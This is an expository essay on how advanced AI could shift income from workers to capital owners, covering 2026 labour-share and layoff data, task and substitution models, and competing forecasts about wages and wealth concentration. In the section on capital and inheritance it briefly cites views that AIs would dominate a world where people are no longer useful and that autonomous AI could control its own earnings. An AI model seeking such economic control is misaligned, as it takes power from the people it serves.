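# Sharing the gains of advanced AI: redistribution and the middle class as conditions for the transition

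## Where incomes come from now and what AI has changed so far

Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages. If AI could do most paid work, they might no longer be able to, because the income from production would go largely to whoever owned the machines. Some economists, AI companies and political writers argue that such a transition can go well only if its gains reach most people and leave them with a secure income. Some of them have a stake in the argument. The AI company OpenAI, for example, needs the public to accept its technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called in April 2026 for taxes on robots and a national wealth fund, according to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), an essay from CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

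Economists use "transformative AI" to mean AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with robots where needed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) set a higher bar in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, requiring that unaided machines do every valuable task better than people. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked the contributors to a conference volume to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", as they describe in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems that match the best human minds in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. No AI available in 2026 has transformed the economy in this way, so all the evidence on jobs and pay concerns weaker AI.

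### Wages, capital income and transfers

Household income comes from three main sources. Wages, with benefits such as employer health insurance, pay people for working. Capital income pays them for owning things, and includes profits, dividends, interest, rents and gains on assets. Transfers are payments from government, such as state pensions and unemployment benefit. In the US national accounts, pay and benefits make up roughly three-fifths of personal income; interest, dividends and rent about a fifth; and transfers a little under a fifth. Self-employment earnings are counted separately. Together these add to slightly more than the whole because the accounts then subtract social insurance contributions. The accounts leave out rises in share and house prices, so they understate what owners gain when those prices go up.

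Few households have the average mix of income sources. Working-age people without much property live almost entirely on pay, retired people rely on transfers, and capital income goes mostly to the rich. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech he gave as a governor of the US central bank, said the top fifth of American households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the bottom fifth received 3%. Wealth is far more concentrated, with the top tenth of households owning 59% of it and the bottom half less than 3%.

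Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. They attribute these differences to the fact that people can accumulate and inherit capital, whereas everyone has exactly one brain and can't accumulate or inherit more. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

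Those figures give a rough idea of what a shift from wages to profits would do. If a dollar of national income moved from pay to owners, and owners received it in proportion to their existing wealth, the top tenth of American households would get 59 cents and the bottom half less than three cents. The real split would probably be more unequal, since share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general.

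The middle class is usually defined as households with incomes between about two-thirds of the national median and twice the median. These households often own assets, typically a home and a retirement account, but they bought them out of wages and need wages to keep them. Navin Girishankar argues in the CSIS essay that a long spell of white-collar unemployment would therefore cut incomes and also keep families from turning wages into assets in the usual way, because they would run down savings, draw on retirement accounts and put off buying a home.

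Governments can respond through redistribution or predistribution. Redistribution taxes some people's income or wealth and pays the money to others, as with a state pension funded from income tax. Predistribution changes who owns assets or earns wages before any taxes and transfers, as with a fund that gives each newborn a block of shares. The difference is important to only some versions of the argument about AI.

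### What "precondition" can mean

Many people think it would be better to share the gains from AI. Some make the stronger claim that sharing is a precondition, without which no acceptable transition is possible, but they do not all mean the same thing by this.

The claim that AI's gains must be shared is sometimes about justice. On this view, it would be wrong for AI to make a country much richer while leaving most of its people no better off, or worse off, whatever else happened. A society could go through an unjust transition and still end up rich and orderly, so evidence about riots or elections cannot refute the claim. Arguments about who deserves or owns the gains can weaken it, as can showing that most people would gain anyway through cheaper goods.

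Other writers predict that without sharing the gains, the transition would be unstable or fail, because voters would stop it or customers without wages would stop buying. Jason Draho of the bank UBS gave a mild version in *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, when he said that if workers' share of income keeps falling sharply, "politics start to push back". A government able to suppress opposition, or an economy that could run on the spending of the rich and of firms, would count against the prediction.

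The claim can also be about power. People whose work nobody needs may lose their bargaining power with employers and the state, and may be unable to regain it. That could happen even in a peaceful country with generous benefits, since whoever pays the benefits could later cut them. On this view, a monthly payment may be fair and prevent unrest but still leave most people dependent. Advocates of predistribution stress this risk, though the value of shares also depends on the law that protects their owners.

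An argument that works for one of these meanings does not carry over to the others. Proof that the economy needs consumers, for example, would give a government a reason to keep people spending but not to give them a vote.

### Employment and layoffs in 2026

Most people who want a paid job still have one. *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% the month before. But employment fell by 6,000 jobs in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by about a million in twelve months. Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons.

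The most quoted evidence of AI's part in this comes from companies' announcements. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that employers attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of 170 million. The count misses displacement (the loss of jobs or tasks to machines) that happens without announced layoffs, such as through hiring freezes, unadvertised vacancies, and teams that shrink as people leave.

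The tally can also overstate how many jobs AI has replaced. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm keeps a similar tally, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for them was going to AI. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres may well name AI as the reason, even if AI has not taken over their work. The tallies also fluctuate more than one would expect from a steady technological change. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and then, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), 20,992 in November.

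In Goldman's model, the net drag was about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June, which over a year is less than a tenth of one per cent of the labour force. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg points out that one number should not be subtracted from the other, because announced layoffs and deviations from a trend are different measures, and the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished.

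A survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests that AI is an even smaller cause of job loss. It covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, while 39% had added staff. Among firms that do not use AI, 12% had cut staff. Of the firms that cut staff, 9% said AI played an important role, and another 24% said it played a minor one. Growing firms may be the ones that buy AI, so the comparison cannot show how many people they would have hired without it. But the results are hard to reconcile with large-scale replacement of workers.

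### Young workers in exposed jobs

Averages like these can hide losses in a small group, and the best-documented candidate is people in their early twenties starting out in office and computing work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by exposure, roughly the extent to which AI can do the tasks involved, and tracked employment in each age group. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025, and a version of the paper from that year put it at 16%.

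The 19% is a difference between two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. The gap grows when employers hire fewer beginners in exposed work, but also when less exposed work expands.

The cause is in dispute. Exposed occupations include many software and office jobs, which were also sensitive to the rise in interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews this literature, argues that if economic shocks explain part of the change in demand for exposed work, a decline in exposed occupations is hard to interpret by itself. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds what its title states. If that is right, chatbots cannot have started the deterioration, though they may have prolonged it.

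Leaving timing aside, the age pattern fits two explanations. AI may do the part of a job that people learn from textbooks and leave the part that takes experience, which would hurt beginners first. Or the cause may be an ordinary slowdown, in which companies also stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone.

Results also differ by data source. Chandar, one of the three economists on the ADP paper, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Both results can be true. The survey is representative but includes few 22-year-olds in any single occupation, while ADP's payroll records are very large but cover only firms that buy its service. A gap confined to one narrow age group would also barely show up in a comparison of whole occupations.

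The picture is similar outside the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research for policymakers, cites one national study from Denmark and one from the United States that found no clear relation between AI and overall employment. It also cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. Effects appeared fastest in freelance markets, where clients can quickly switch to AI. On one online platform, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine-learning programming, so AI lowered demand for some freelancers' work and raised it for others'.

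On balance, entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI seems to have slowed, and AI probably accounts for some of the slowdown, though nobody has yet established how much.

Older workers have kept their jobs so far, but they face larger losses if they are laid off. In its work on past and present technological layoffs, Goldman found the largest losses among displaced workers aged 35 and over, with job searches about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

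### The exposed middle

The middle-income jobs most at risk differ depending on whether risk is judged by what AI can do or by who would struggle afterwards. Judging by what AI can do, the CSIS essay names paralegals, insurance adjusters and customer support staff. It counts roughly 20 million Americans in office, administrative and business operations occupations, where Goldman considers 35% to 46% of tasks technically automatable today. Goldman already sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and puts US call-centre employment 39% below its trend. Data centres are creating demand for electricians and other skilled construction workers.

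Exposure to AI is by itself a poor guide to hardship. Higher-paid and better-educated workers are more exposed than others, as Barr notes, and many of them will use AI to do more or can move to other work. The economists Manning and Aguirre therefore combined exposure with an index of workers' capacity to adapt. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, more exposed workers tend to be better able to adapt, but 7.2 million American workers have high exposure and little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. This figure is probably more useful for middle-class policy than exposure alone, because the group is large enough to matter politically but small enough that ordinary programmes for displaced workers could in principle reach it.

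### A smaller share for workers

Employment has changed little, but the division of income has changed a good deal. The labour share is the part of income paid to workers as wages and benefits. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was between 60% and 66% for most of the post-war period and still above 64% in 2001, according to the economist Ray Perryman in *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (Texas Border Business, 2026).

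A little arithmetic explains how the share can fall while pay rises. The labour share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay including benefits rose 4.5%, output per hour 2.1% and the price of output 4.1%. Because pay grew more slowly than output per hour and its price combined, labor's share of output fell by about 1.7%, from roughly 53.9% to 53.0%. Hourly pay still rose 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices.

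Average hourly earnings, which leave out benefits, did worse, rising 3.0% in the year to November. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute put inflation at 3.5% to 4.0% and said real wages had been falling year over year for at least seven months. The progressive site Common Dreams quoted her in *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*.

The figure is lower in a second official series. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income is the total income in the economy, about $33 trillion a year, so one percentage point is about $330 billion.

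The two series differ mainly in whom they count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series covers businesses outside farming, about 76% of the economy, and leaves out government, non-profits and the notional rent that homeowners pay themselves. It assumes the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees and counts that amount as labour income. The income series covers the whole economy but counts only employees as workers, so it excludes everything the self-employed earn from labour income. Both series have fallen, so the decline is unlikely to be a result of how either one is defined.

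Tax law may explain some of the fall in labor's share of income. More American firms now pass their profits straight to their owners, who pay tax on them as individuals, so a law-firm partner's earnings can appear as profit in the income data. Gould agrees that this explains part of the fall but thinks weak bargaining power explains more. Some of the income that workers don't receive goes to equipment and taxes rather than to shareholders. Perryman cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers wear on equipment, a cost that rises as firms buy computers that soon need replacing, and about 10 cents goes to taxes. After those deductions, the share of net income going to profits, interest and rents rose from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6% recently.

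AI cannot have caused most of the fall in employees' share of income. That share peaked at about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 and fell fastest after 2000, and economists blame several causes, including cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very large, very productive firms. The recent drop is different because the AI boom has helped raise domestic corporate profits, which reached a record 13.2% of income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from less than 20%, and they employ few people for their size. According to the Hindustan Times story, Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about six times as much last year as the retailer Walmart, with fewer than a tenth of the employees.

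Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware, is the clearest case. Employees' pay there fell from 43.03% of GDP in 2024 to a record low of 41.27% in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高* (2026). Tsai Yu-tai, an official at the statistics office, attributed the fall to the growth of electronics, which needs a lot of machinery and relatively few workers. He added that households receive part of company profits as dividends.

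Income can move from labour to capital without machines replacing anyone, because industries that pay out little in wages are growing faster than the rest. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, suggests that AI could also lower the labour share without raising unemployment. It can do some of the tasks of highly paid people, so a computer science graduate may still find work, but at a lower salary than expected. This is plausible, but so far there is much less evidence for it than for the boom in profits.

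About 25% of American business establishments used AI in the latest census survey, and roughly another 28% expected to within six months. A technology at that stage can have small effects on employment now and large ones later, so steady overall jobs figures are weak evidence about the effects of transformative AI. Stronger evidence would be a gap opening among experienced workers like the one among 22-year-olds, or a fall in the labour share in industries that buy AI, such as insurance or law, as well as in those that sell it.

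## How AI could move income from workers to owners

So far AI has affected the labour share mainly by enlarging industries that earn high profits and employ few people. Transformative AI could lower it much further by doing the work that employers now pay people to do. Economists usually analyse this with a task model, which treats each job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

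### Tasks and the ceiling on pay

Suppose a customer support worker answers ten enquiries an hour, and an AI system can answer them just as well for $1.50 each. No employer would want to pay much more than $15 an hour for that work. If the AI's price falls to 50 cents per enquiry, that limit falls to $5. The limit applies only to this task, so a worker who can earn $20 doing something else will leave. Pay for other work may also fall if many people switch to the same few tasks, or if machines can do those tasks too.

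Automation also raises demand for labour, because cheaper support leaves firms and customers with more money to spend on things that still require human work. An AI that costs slightly less than the worker displaces as many people as one that costs almost nothing, but it saves far less money, so it is more likely to lower wages overall.

The effect of automation on pay within an occupation depends on which tasks are automated. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software automated the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work was more specialised, so pay rose but fewer people qualified. In warehouses, inventory systems automated the harder tasks, which opened the job to more people, so employment grew and pay fell.

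In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the jobs that still need a person may pay well, but there are so few of them that total labour income shrinks towards nothing. Rising salaries in those jobs would therefore be poor evidence that workers in general were doing well.

### The elasticity of substitution

Whether owners or workers gain as machines multiply depends on which input is scarce. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates this with the owners of wells in a desert. They earn a lot while water is scarce. If they all keep digging, the price of water can fall faster than the quantity rises, and their total income drops even though they own more wells. Machines can lose value in the same way when there aren't enough people to operate them.

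The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this effect is. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If the elasticity is constant and firms pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

capital share ÷ labour share = starting ratio × (growth in capital per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where σ is the elasticity. Take an economy in which workers receive 60% of income and owners 40%, a starting ratio of 0.667, and give each worker ten times as much capital. At an elasticity of 1.5 the exponent is one-third, and ten to the power of one-third is 2.15. The ratio rises to 1.44, which gives workers 41% of income. At an elasticity of 0.6 the exponent is minus two-thirds, the ratio falls to 0.144, and workers receive 87%.

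The same assumptions give the changes in output and pay:

| Elasticity | Labour share after | Output per worker | Hourly pay | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 87% | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 0.55 times |
| 1.0 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.6, owners with ten times as many machines earn little more than half as much from them as before. If it is 1.5, workers get a much smaller share of income, but their pay still doubles. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that wages are falling, and several forecasts of AI's effects predict both a collapsing labour share and higher pay.

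AI can reduce workers' share of income while still raising their wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) contains a model in which labour and AI capital substitute for each other and both work with ordinary capital. More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only when that elasticity is above one divided by ordinary capital's share of income. If ordinary capital's share is a third, the threshold for wages is 3. In the model's baseline, 10% more AI capital raises wages and cuts the labour share by about 1%, from 53% of output to about 52.5%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) similarly estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while reducing the labour share. Workers in particular occupations could still lose income even as the average rises, and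 the gains to capital would widen inequality because so few people own much of it.

Past evidence mostly puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the US economy is not highly substitutable for labour. They add that inventors mostly design machines to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarcer input. If the elasticity is below 1, accumulating ordinary machines should help workers. But transformative AI could raise the elasticity itself, in which case estimates from 1961 to 2017 would be of little use for predicting what follows.

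### Tool, partial automation and full automation

Growiec and colleagues built their model around that possibility. They write output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human thinking, and AI is software. Human thinking and AI together provide the instructions that physical capital needs. An excavator is useless without someone or something to operate it, so the elasticity between hardware and instructions is always below 1. The elasticity between human thinking and AI changes as AI improves.

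If AI remains a tool, people and AI complement each other. Software can grow far faster than the number of people, so human thinking becomes the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues expect AI's share of income to rise at first, though the formula above doesn't explain why. Under the formula, that share shrinks towards zero as software multiplies, and workers and owners of hardware divide income much as they do now. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that fits this case: human cognitive work has complemented digital software in recent decades.

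Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks by itself and people must do the others. Workers move to those remaining tasks, where they are scarce and earn well. Over time these tasks absorb more and more spending, because services whose productivity barely rises become expensive compared with everything else, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. AI raises output much more than it would as a mere tool, and inequality may stay high for longer, but the division of income between labour and hardware eventually stabilises again.

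Full automation breaks the pattern because no essential task needs a person. Human and artificial thinking become substitutes, and AI's output far exceeds what people can add, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

In this model, the companies that own the AI collect the income only at first. Software costs almost nothing to copy and can spread across all existing computers and robots, whereas each additional robot takes materials, energy and factory time. Hardware is therefore the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%. Before then, the AI companies' share may jump and then fall back. Because ownership of these companies is more concentrated than ownership of hardware, inequality could be at its worst during the transition. The size of the jump depends partly on how much existing machinery, designed for human operators, AI can run.

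That result depends on software continuing to grow faster than hardware. If the two grew at the same rate, hardware's share would settle below 100% and the owners of AI models would receive the rest. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly power out of their framework, but a company that alone controlled the best AI model could also restrict access to keep its price up. They give no dates either, so the framework is more useful for working out who would own the scarce input than for predicting how soon wages would suffer. A shortage of robots could benefit manual workers for a time while office workers lost out.

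### Wages when computers can do all work

Labour's share of income can disappear without pay disappearing. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analysed an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the knowledge to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or compute. He is a Yale economist and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

AGI in this sense makes it possible to replace people, but using compute still has a cost. Suppose that imitating an hour of an accountant's work would use compute that could otherwise earn $30. An employer would pay the accountant up to $30, because hiring a person frees that compute for something else. In the long run, output becomes roughly:

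output = A × (all compute + the compute needed to replicate all human work)

where A is what a unit of compute can produce. People are paid as though they were computers of a certain size. Before AGI, more computers made workers more productive. Here more computers only add to the total, so once A has settled, wages stop rising while output continues to grow with compute. Each worker's income stays level as a fraction of an economy that keeps expanding.

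Some work may remain entirely human. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy and food production are plausible bottlenecks. Live performance and hospitality may be supplementary, and firms may never automate them. But wages for supplementary work can't keep rising, because firms would automate it if the wage exceeded the cost of the compute needed to replace the workers.

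Restrepo accepts part of the common argument that comparative advantage protects workers. Even a country that is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what it does least badly, and Restrepo agrees that people would still have useful things to do. But Restrepo also shows why AI would do every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, their number would limit its output, which would hold back the whole economy while everything else grew.

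Restrepo's figures also indicate how far computing capacity is from matching human brains. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could do about 10^21 in 2023, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times from its 2023 level, which would take about two decades at one doubling a year. The long-run estimate he uses is 10^54, at which point compute would far exceed human work. The comparison is rough, because replicating a particular job may take much more or much less compute than matching a whole brain.

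He also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A small group of workers who moved to a zone without AGI and produced as they did before would earn their old wages. If workers outside the zone earned less, moving people into it would raise output. That is impossible if markets have already put everyone where they produce most, so total pay outside must be at least as high.

The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo replies that total income from wages, land and similar inputs would still not fall, but people who own no land could be worse off. The proof also applies only to total wages, so workers in some occupations could lose heavily.

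Which workers lose depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly, with temporary declines as people move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers whose skills are still needed earn a large scarcity premium, but lose it abruptly when AI can do their last remaining task. A professional who had taken out a mortgage based on that premium would then be at serious risk of default.

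### Capital and inheritance

When wages make up only a small part of national income, what people own largely determines how rich they are. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited the concentration. Once AI and robots can replace labour, this limit disappears. They call the result full automation, meaning that every product has an automated version or a close substitute and that capital is abundant.

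If all wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient of American incomes would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the figure for wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise even further than that, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. The gains would go to shareholders, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Some would go to the owners of private firms, which ordinary savers can't buy into and which hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

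Differences in saving and returns would then compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, but one earns 7% a year and the other 5%, the family earning 7% will have 2.6 times as much after 50 years. Today a new generation can catch up by saving some of its wages. Without much labour income, a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back, and children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much they passed on.

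Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments taxed capital heavily, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start of the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs. They don't predict when this would begin. Their conclusion assumes that owners keep their property, and Piketty's mechanism doesn't determine who would win a conflict over ownership. Zvi replies in *Dos Capital* that AIs would dominate a world in which people were no longer useful, and that such a world would not stay stable long enough for these inheritances to matter. Growiec and colleagues describe a related case in which autonomous AI controls its own earnings and the human-owned part of the economy gradually becomes negligible.

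### How far capital can grow

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a great deal, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he objects to Trammell and Patel's jump from there to 100%, which requires capital to grow relative to labour without limit.

People build machines only if the return covers wear, obsolescence and a reward for delaying consumption. Albrecht puts that reward at 3% to 5% a year and suggests that leading AI hardware could lose 30% of its value annually. For the stock of machines to keep growing, the return would then have to stay above roughly 33%, however many already existed. If it fell below that, the stock would stop growing and labour would keep a positive share of income.

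The worked example above supports him. If the starting stock of capital is worth three years' output, an extra dollar of it earns about 13 cents a year before depreciation. With ten times as much capital per worker and an elasticity of 1.5, it earns about 6 cents, and with unlimited capital about 2 cents. Nobody would keep saving for so low a return, so an elasticity above 1 isn't enough unless the machines also get much better or cheaper.

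An economy in which robots build robots might double its capital quickly, and Trammell and Patel think its interest rates would be many times higher than 5%. Obsolescence is also a weaker barrier to building up capital than it looks, because AI hardware loses value mainly when newer hardware gives more for the same money, so each dollar saved also buys more capacity than before. Buildings and power plants wear out far more slowly than chips. The dispute is over how much of its own value an automated economy could reproduce each year, which nobody can measure yet.

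Albrecht also thinks labour's share could go to zero if machines and people were perfect substitutes, because labour would then be worthless. In Restrepo's model, perfect substitution doesn't make labour worthless, because workers still earn the cost of the compute they save. Their share of income goes to zero only as compute grows.

The economist Garett Jones gives two ways capital's share of income could instead fall to zero. *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents them as a thought experiment. Capital could remain a strict complement to labour and become almost worthless in huge quantities, or it could become so abundant that, like air, it has no price. Albrecht's hurdle counts against the version with free capital, since investors would stop building machines long before their returns fell to zero. But the exercise does show that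 abundance alone doesn't make owners rich.

### Paying for people

Customers may want some things because a person provides them. A chess engine beats any grandmaster, but people still watch grandmasters play each other. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the human is part of the product. He includes art, nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy and hospitality, and estimates that such fields employ nearly 50 million Americans.

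Imas argues that the sector will grow as automation makes other things cheap. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. He cites a 2021 study that attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Richer households already spend a larger share of their income on eating out, entertainment and education.

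In an experiment co-run by Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44%, but of AI-made work by only 21%. Bidders seem to think of AI work as reproducible even when only one copy exists. The result suggests that customers may keep paying extra for a person's involvement, but originality matters more in art than in, say, insurance.

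A little arithmetic shows how powerful even a mild preference could be. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, uses a formula for satisfaction:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose each person has K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services. Machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction, and human services at most one. Even so, if L stays at 1, people would spend 9% of their money on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, more of them adds little satisfaction, so people spend their money on whatever is still scarce.

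Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new things for machines to make. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people now spend it on new goods such as cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation, including the machines and buildings they use, account for only 1.1% of American GDP. Trammell also points out that human services take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if the ride is free, and as automated entertainment improves, people give up more by spending an evening at the theatre.

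The strongest evidence for Trammell's view is a study by Joachim Hubmer, which both economists cite. It found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. Labour's share of income has fallen anyway, because new technology raised the use of capital by more than rising incomes raised demand for labour. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall further, and claims only that it will stay substantial and that spending and jobs will move to the relational sector.

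Trammell's historical comparison is less decisive about care and teaching than about singing, because care and teaching have become large parts of rich economies. Nobody knows how much of their value comes from a human presence and how much from the fact that machines couldn't do the work. Imas makes a good case that many people would still have jobs, but not that they would still receive most of the income.

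### Weak links and slow adoption

Forecasts of a labour share near zero all assume that machines eventually do every essential task. If machines can't do a few of those tasks, those few can slow everything else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call such tasks weak links. Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, finds that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation helps because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, but the tasks that still need people limit the gains.

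According to slides from Stanford (2026) that present their model, software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Computers do vastly more than they did decades ago, but their price has fallen so fast that they still account for a small share of income. AI may be different. Patel points out, in an interview with Imas and Trammell, that an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are available. That is what would happen if smarter models kept creating new uses for computing power.

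Jones and Tonetti's model can produce almost any long-run division of income, according to a Princeton summary of their talk (2026). Labour's share goes to zero if machines automate all tasks, while capital's share goes to zero if some tasks permanently need people. In the baseline, the human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income, as it did for much of the twentieth century. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in every case. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes the delay to weak links, the tasks that hold back output, almost all of which have to go before growth accelerates. According to a review of the essay on the Conversable Economist blog (2026), the effects on growth are likely to be modest for a decade or two even if AI capabilities continue to improve rapidly.

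Some weak links come from how people organise work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would still check AI's output and accept liability for it in high-stakes fields, and would still set goals where nobody knows what to look for. Licensing rules also keep work for people in law and medicine. Companies may keep a person on a task if one error could ruin the whole product. Patel notes that reliability could later become a reason to remove people, since a fast automated production line might have no room for a slow and fallible human step. Trammell regards licences and legal limits as temporary, because more efficient systems would tend to outcompete those that keep them.

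A slow transition can still hurt workers. Imas cites American telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared over about 20 years from 1920. Most found other work, but at lower pay, and because unemployment didn't rise suddenly, governments weren't forced to respond. A slower transition gives workers time to adjust and societies time to prepare, but it doesn't change where the labour share ends up.

### Telling the forecasts apart

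Each forecast depends on an assumption that evidence could eventually support or undermine.

| Forecast | What it turns on | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and colleagues: hardware takes nearly all income | AI does every essential task, and software outgrows hardware | Profits move from AI developers to owners of chips, robots and power |
| Restrepo: labour's share vanishes but total pay holds up | Compute keeps growing and no other input runs short | Pay in automated occupations follows the cost of compute |
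| Trammell and Patel: wealth concentrates without limit | Machines can reproduce themselves profitably without people | Returns stay high as capital piles up |
| Albrecht: labour keeps a reduced share | Returns eventually fall below what savers need | Returns drop as capital piles up |
| Imas: the relational sector keeps labour's share substantial | Customers still pay for human involvement when machines are equally good | Price premiums persist in care and teaching after good AI versions appear |
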